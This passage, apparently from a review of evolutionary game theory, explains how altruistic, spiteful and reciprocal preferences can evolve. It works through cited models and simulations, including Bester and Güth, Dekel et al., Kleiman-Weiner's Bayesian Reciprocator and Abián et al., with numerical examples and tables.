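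Tit-for-tat became less common once the researchers drew symmetric games of every kind, because repeating the partner's last move no longer meant returning a favour. Agents with a weight of 0 took over, and about 70% of them did not infer their co-player's weight while 30% did. When the researchers included asymmetric games, the selfish agents that made this inference dominated. Inference therefore gave a greater advantage as the games became more varied. However, none of the agents could make its own weight conditional, and the weight that survived was 0.

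### Weights that others can see

Economists study such questions with the "indirect evolutionary approach", in which preferences determine behaviour, behaviour determines material payoffs, and payoffs determine which preferences spread. Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, used it to show that a constant altruistic weight can be stable. Their result needs four premises:

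1. Preferences spread according to material payoff.
2. Each player knows the other's weight.
3. Each player chooses the action that is best by its own preferences, given what the other will do.
4. More effort from one player raises the other's payoff and makes the other want to put in more effort too.

Two players' actions are strategic complements if more of one player's action encourages the other to do more, and strategic substitutes if it encourages the other to do less. Bester and Güth found that the outcome depends on whether the players' actions are complements or substitutes.

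A small game shows why. Suppose two players each choose an effort, and each earns

own effort × (12 + k × other's effort − own effort)

With k = 1/2, the efforts are complements. Two selfish players each choose an effort of 8 and earn 64. If a player with w = 1/3 replaces one of them, it chooses 8.7. The selfish player anticipates this and raises its own effort to 8.2. The caring player's extra effort lowers its own payoff slightly, but the co-player's response raises it by more.

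| Player | Earns against a selfish player | Earns against a caring player |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish (w = 0) | 64.0 | 66.9 |
| Caring (w = 1/3) | 64.3 | 67.5 |

The caring player earns more than a selfish player would, whichever co-player it meets, so the caring weight can spread among selfish players and resist invasion by them. In this game the stable weight is k / (2 − k), which is 1/3 when k = 1/2.

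The same formula gives −0.2 when k = −1/2, so evolution favours spite when each player's effort harms the other, as when two firms sell in the same market. A player known to be spiteful puts in more effort, and its co-player responds by putting in less. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* recounts that Bolle (2000), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable? And envy and malevolence?*, and Possajennikov, in a separate paper that year, replied to Bester and Güth by extending the model to explain stable spite in such interactions. Altruism and spite both work as commitments, because the co-player knows what the agent will want to do and has to take it into account.

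### Weights that others cannot see

The second premise fails when weights are hidden. In the game with k = 1/2, suppose that players expect everyone they meet to behave like the majority. A caring newcomer among selfish players still chooses an effort of 8.7, but its co-players stay at 8, so it earns 63.6 instead of 64. A selfish newcomer among caring players chooses 8.25 while they stay at 9, and it earns 68.1 to their 67.5. Selfishness wins because an agent's caring no longer changes what its co-player does.

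Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, proved a more general result for two-person games between randomly matched players. If players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, and every strict equilibrium, where a player who alone changes action does worse, is stable. In the prisoner's dilemma used in earlier sections, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so it is the only stable outcome when preferences are hidden.

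Visible preferences also undermine mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose everyone defects and earns 1. Newcomers who defect on the residents but cooperate with each other earn 1 against residents, as residents do, and 3 against each other, so they spread. To do this, they need to recognise each other and have a preference that depends on the co-player, which a constant weight can't provide.

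Dekel and colleagues' result is about behaviour, and different weights can produce the same behaviour. In a single donation game with a cost-to-benefit ratio (c/b) of 1/5, agents with hidden weights of 0 and 0.1 both refuse to donate, so they earn the same payoff and selection can't favour either.

Agents that estimate a co-player's weight have only partial information about it, and the kind of uncertainty matters. Dekel and colleagues found that a signal which fully reveals the opponent's preferences can destabilise a strict equilibrium even if players rarely receive it. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that an almost uninformative signal never does so, however often players receive it. In the example above, newcomers who cooperate only after a rare but certain identification lose nothing against residents and gain from each other. If their signal is barely better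 than a guess, most of their cooperation goes to residents, who defect on them.

Hidden caring can also survive if caring agents meet each other more often than by chance, which is called assortment. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that earlier models of evolving preferences needed either assortment or public preferences. In a single donation game, if a giver's chance of meeting a giver is higher than a refuser's by r, the giver gains r × b relative to the refuser and loses c. With b = 5 and c = 1, givers do better than refusers when r is above 1/5.

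### Weights that depend on the co-player's type

Sethi and Somanathan (2001), in *Preference evolution and reciprocity*, let the weight depend on the co-player's preferences. Their players put a positive weight on the payoffs of sufficiently altruistic players and a negative weight on those of materialists, who care only about their own payoff. The rule resembles Levine's but compares the two players' altruism:

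w_ij = [a_i + k × (a_j − a_i)] / (1 + k)

Here a_i is the player's own altruism, between 0 and 1, and k is now the strength of the comparison. A player with a = 0.6 and k = 2 has a weight of 0.2 towards players of its own type and −0.2 towards materialists, who have a = 0. Under Levine's rule, a player with a positive coefficient never has a negative weight towards a materialist.

Sethi and Somanathan showed that such reciprocal preferences can invade a population of materialists, with or without assortment, in a class of aggregative games, where each player's payoff depends on its own action and the total of everyone's actions. The effort game with efforts as substitutes (−1/2 in the payoff formula) illustrates the effect when all players can see each other's preferences.

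| Agent | Earns against a selfish player | A selfish player earns against it | Earns against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Constant weight of 0.2 | 22.8 | 23.7 | 23.4 |
| Conditional, 0.2 or −0.2 | 23.1 | 22.4 | 23.4 |

The constant-weight agent can't spread among selfish players, because it earns 22.8 while they earn 23.0, and a selfish newcomer could invade a population of constant-weight agents. The conditional agent does better than selfish players both when it is the newcomer and when they are. It gains as much with its own kind as the constant-weight agent does, and its spite makes selfish players put in less effort.

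The advantage disappears if the conditional agent's preferences are hidden. Even if it correctly identifies a selfish co-player, that co-player doesn't know the agent's preferences and keeps its effort at 4.8, so the conditional agent earns 22.98 instead of 23.04. If the co-player's preferences are hidden as well, the agent doesn't know which weight to use. For conditional preferences to help, both players must therefore see each other's preferences or interact long enough to infer them from behaviour.

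### Reciprocators that infer types from behaviour

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' agents could not see each other's preferences, so their Bayesian Reciprocator, which weights a co-player's payoff by its belief that the co-player is of its own type, had to infer types from actions. They put it in populations of ten with selfish agents and altruists. Each round gave one player a randomly drawn choice of ways to help others. Helping lowered the player's payoff by 1 on average and raised the recipient's by the same amount plus a further amount averaging 5. With a probability of 0.025, a player took a random action instead of the one it intended.

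When each pair played fewer than three rounds, the selfish type won. With three or more rounds, the reciprocator was the most common type in the steady state, and average payoffs in the population were much higher. In nine-round matches, reciprocators outcompeted selfish agents as long as the error rate was below 0.3. At higher error rates, they needed longer matches to do so, because each move revealed less about the player. The results were similar for other values of the agent's starting belief. The reciprocator also outcompeted an agent that tried to keep its total payoff equal to its partner's.

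Reciprocators can succeed without repeated encounters if agents are likely enough to see one another's moves. In another set of runs, no pair met more than once, and the researchers varied the chance that everyone saw a given move. Selfish agents won when that chance was low, and reciprocators won as it rose.

The researchers also compared the agent with classic strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in populations of 100. These included unconditional cooperation and defection, tit-for-tat, a more forgiving version of it, and a strategy that tries to extort a larger share. Two others did best among the cooperative strategies when the Bayesian Reciprocator was absent:

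- Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if the partner cooperated and changes it if the partner defected. It was the most common type when players moved at the same time.
- Forgiver defects only after a round in which it cooperated and the partner defected. It was the most common type when players took turns.

Both succeeded only where errors were rare and the benefit of cooperation was large compared with its cost. Unconditional defection took over elsewhere. Once the Bayesian Reciprocator joined, it became the most common type at nearly all the settings tested, in both versions of the game and with the same parameters. The classic cooperative strategies broke down at error rates above 0.1, while the reciprocator kept winning at two to three times that rate. Unconditional defection still won the shortest matches when errors were frequent or benefits were low.

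Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues attribute this to the agent's graded beliefs. Generous tit-for-tat forgives every partner with the same fixed probability, and win-stay, lose-shift cooperates half of the time with a player that always defects. The Bayesian Reciprocator's forgiveness depends on how much it already trusts its partner. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian Reciprocator, because its list of possible types included all of its rivals. The populations also contained no agent that pretended to care about its partner until the stakes were high enough to defect.

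### How altruists can let selfish players back in

The Bayesian Reciprocator usually recognises a selfish partner within a few interactions. It takes longer to tell an altruist from another Reciprocator, because the two act differently only when the Reciprocator distrusts its partner or when helping requires a large sacrifice. These situations seldom arise in a population where everyone cooperates, so a rare altruist earns about as much as everyone else.

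Selection can't remove a type that earns as much as the others, but the type can spread by chance, which is called drift. In a standard Moran process, a single newcomer with average payoffs eventually takes over a population of N with probability 1/N. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that newcomers can take over even at a slight disadvantage, and that such invasions can act as stepping stones between types and cause the population to cycle. They therefore report each type's average share of the population, not just the most common type.

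A simplified donation game illustrates how a selfish newcomer fares after altruists have entered the population by drift. Suppose ten players meet in pairs for nine rounds, and in every round each player can give up 1 to give the other 5. Reciprocators stop helping after one refusal and treat altruists as they treat each other.

| Other nine players | Selfish newcomer | Each reciprocator | Each altruist |
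|---|---|---|---|
| 9 reciprocators | 45 | 287 | none |
| 4 reciprocators, 5 altruists | 245 | 287 | 279 |
| 3 reciprocators, 6 altruists | 285 | 287 | 279 |
| 2 reciprocators, 7 altruists | 325 | 287 | 279 |

A selfish newcomer among seven altruists earns more than any of them, so selfishness spreads. Altruists alone are harmless, but they sustain selfish players, who would otherwise die out. Reciprocators do better than altruists once a selfish player is present, but this helps only if enough reciprocators remain.

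The Bayesian Reciprocator protects against this drift by refusing to help altruists it has identified, which lowers their payoffs and makes them less likely to spread. Under the alternative rule described earlier, an agent would care about altruists as much as its own kind. Altruists would then earn average payoffs and could spread by drift, leaving the population open to selfish invaders. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not test such a rule.

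### Bayesian tit-for-tat

In a second model of inference, selection favours altruists, so they enter a cooperative population more easily. Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, studied an agent with no caring weight. It estimates how likely its co-player is to cooperate after cooperation and after defection, then adopts the most probable strategy as its own. It starts with no idea of the co-player's strategy and cooperates half the time in the first round.

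The players face a donation game that can be in a rich state, where the benefit is 10 times the cost, or a poor one, where it is twice the cost. Any defection in the rich state moves the game to the poor one. The researchers compared three rules for returning to the rich state: both players must cooperate, at least one must, or the game returns whatever they do. After each round, the match continues with a probability of 0.9, so it lasts about ten rounds on average.

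Patra and colleagues tested the Bayesian tit-for-tat agent against 1,296 fixed strategies in a very large population. Unconditional defectors couldn't invade a population of these agents. Under the first two return rules, strategies that answered cooperation in the rich state with cooperation at most 40% of the time couldn't invade either. Unconditional cooperators could, because two Bayesian tit-for-tat players sometimes defect on each other by mistake, while two unconditional cooperators always get the full benefit of mutual cooperation. The researchers warn that defectors can then invade the cooperators, but they expect this to be much less likely in a population that also contains tit-for-tat players.

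They also simulated populations of 100 that began with everyone defecting. Cooperation rose much higher when Bayesian tit-for-tat was among the possible mutants than without it. The gain was small in one case, where one player's cooperation was enough to restore the rich state and Bayesian tit-for-tat appeared no more often than any other mutant. But the eight other strategies included none that always cooperate or play tit-for-tat in the rich state, which are the ones that threaten the agent most. The simulations show that inference can help a population escape from defection, but not how long the population would stay out of defection if unconditional cooperators were present.

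### What adaptation costs

An adaptive agent loses payoff while it is learning. The Bayesian Reciprocator gives to strangers, so a lone reciprocator among nine selfish players loses 1 to each of them before it stops. In the simplified donation game above, two reciprocators among eight selfish players earn more than the selfish ones only if matches last at least five rounds, because each reciprocator has only the other to make up for eight early losses. With three reciprocators, three rounds are enough. The first few reciprocators can therefore fail to spread in a selfish population even when a larger group would thrive.

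A second problem is that any rule that withdraws care from bad partners will sometimes withdraw it from good ones. The damage depends on whether both sides know what happened. When all moves were public and pairs met only once, the Bayesian Reciprocator still sustained cooperation at rates of accidental action above 0.20. When players instead misperceived moves, selfish agents took over at an error rate of 0.075. Everyone sees an accidental refusal, so they can interpret the response to it as justified. But a player who misperceives a move may react to a refusal that nobody else saw, and the reaction then looks like unprovoked selfishness.

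Inference also has drawbacks. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, asked why people reason only a few steps deep about each other's beliefs. In their model, a level 0 agent tracks how often its opponent makes each choice. A level 1 agent treats its opponent as a level 0 learner and tries to work out what it has learned. The levels continue up to 4, and each agent assumes that its opponent is less sophisticated than itself. Every pair of levels played 512 rounds of two games. In hide-and-seek, one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. In the battle of the sexes, both players gain by making the same choice, but each prefers a different one.

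Devaine and colleagues found that the more sophisticated player won at hide-and-seek, but its advantage shrank as the gap in sophistication grew. Players with deeper models must estimate more unknowns from the same moves, so their predictions are less accurate. They call this an informational cost, and it arises even without a penalty for using more brain tissue or computing time. In the battle of the sexes, going beyond level 2 brought no benefit. In simulated evolution, pure competition favoured level 4, while pure cooperation led to a population of about one third level 1 and two thirds level 2. In longer games, a smaller share of cooperative encounters was enough to keep the population at these lower levels. When the researchers added agents that learn only from their own rewards, those agents survived only in games of about eight rounds or fewer.

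These agents place no weight on others' payoffs, and Devaine and colleagues note that all of them would defect in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever their level. The study therefore measures what it takes to predict others, not how much to care about them. It is relevant to adaptive weights because a more elaborate estimate of the co-player is not always better.

The last drawback is the harm to unconditional altruists and to the group. When a reciprocator exploits an altruist in the simplified game, its payoff rises from 4 to 5 per round and the altruist's falls from 4 to −1, so together they earn 4 instead of 8. This exploitation protects reciprocators from drift, but an agent designed to benefit everyone would have to count the lower total as a loss.

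### A fixed disposition blended with experience

An agent can also combine a fixed disposition with what it has learned about a partner. Abián, Bernad and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity*, simulated groups of 30, 100 and 200 agents over 300 turns of a prisoner's dilemma on a changing network. Each agent has a fixed level of agreeableness, A, between 0 and 1. Its probability of cooperating with a given partner is

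β × A + (1 − β) × (C + A/2) / (C + D + 1/2)

where C and D count the partner's past cooperations and defections towards the agent, and β is the share of the decision that depends on disposition. The formula sets behaviour directly, so A is not a caring weight, but it has a similar role as a constant tendency to help. With a new partner, the probability is A whatever the value of β.

Suppose an agent with A = 0.7 has met a partner that defected all three times. The agent now cooperates with probability 0.22 if β is 0.2 and 0.58 if β is 0.8. With β at 0.8, further defection cannot lower the probability below 0.56.

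Agents also choose their partners. Each agent has a target number of partners, and when it has too many, it tends to drop those that have defected on it most. Agents learn only from their own encounters, without gossip or public reputations. Each partnership reduces an agent's payoff by 2 per turn, so mutual cooperation earns each player a net 1, mutual defection loses each 1, and cooperating with a defector loses 2 while the defector gains 3.

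Whether agreeable agents earned higher payoffs depended on β. In groups of 100 with a balanced mix of dispositions, the rank correlation between agreeableness and payoff after 300 turns was 0.72 when history counted most (β = 0.2), 0.24 at β = 0.5, and −0.75 when disposition counted most (β = 0.8). Even when agreeable agents ended with higher payoffs, they often had lower payoffs at first. At β = 0.5, they took about 10 turns on average to overtake the others in groups with few agreeable agents, and about 45 in groups with many. When many agents are agreeable, most partners are already fairly cooperative, so unusually agreeable agents take longer to stand out and benefit.

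The more agreeable agents did not always do best in the groups that earned the most. Highly agreeable groups had the highest average payoffs. In groups of 100, they averaged 903 per agent at β = 0.5 and 1,012 at β = 0.2, against 330 for a balanced group at β = 0.5. At β = 0.8, however, the more agreeable members of such a group earned less than the others (a correlation of −0.33). Their cooperation benefited everyone, including partners who gave little in return. In groups with few agreeable agents at β = 0.5, by contrast, the more agreeable soon did better than the rest, but in groups of 100 the average agent lost 382 over the whole run and every agent ended with a negative total.

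Relying on history helped the group as well as its agreeable members. Average payoff was higher with β at 0 than at 1 in every condition, by 145 to 806 points per agent. In conditions where agents made money on average, payoffs were also more equal with β at 0, and 1.5% of agents ended with a loss, compared with 11.8% with β at 1.

Abián and colleagues kept every agent's disposition constant, and no agent copied a more successful one, so the model shows which agents earn more but not which dispositions would spread. The correlations suggest that if agents copied high earners, agreeableness would decline at β = 0.8, even in the groups that benefit most from it, and grow at β = 0.2. The model also assumes that agents observe every move correctly and never forget one. Misperceived moves did the most damage to the Bayesian Reciprocator, and the advantage of relying on history could shrink if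 agents sometimes recorded a cooperation as a defection.
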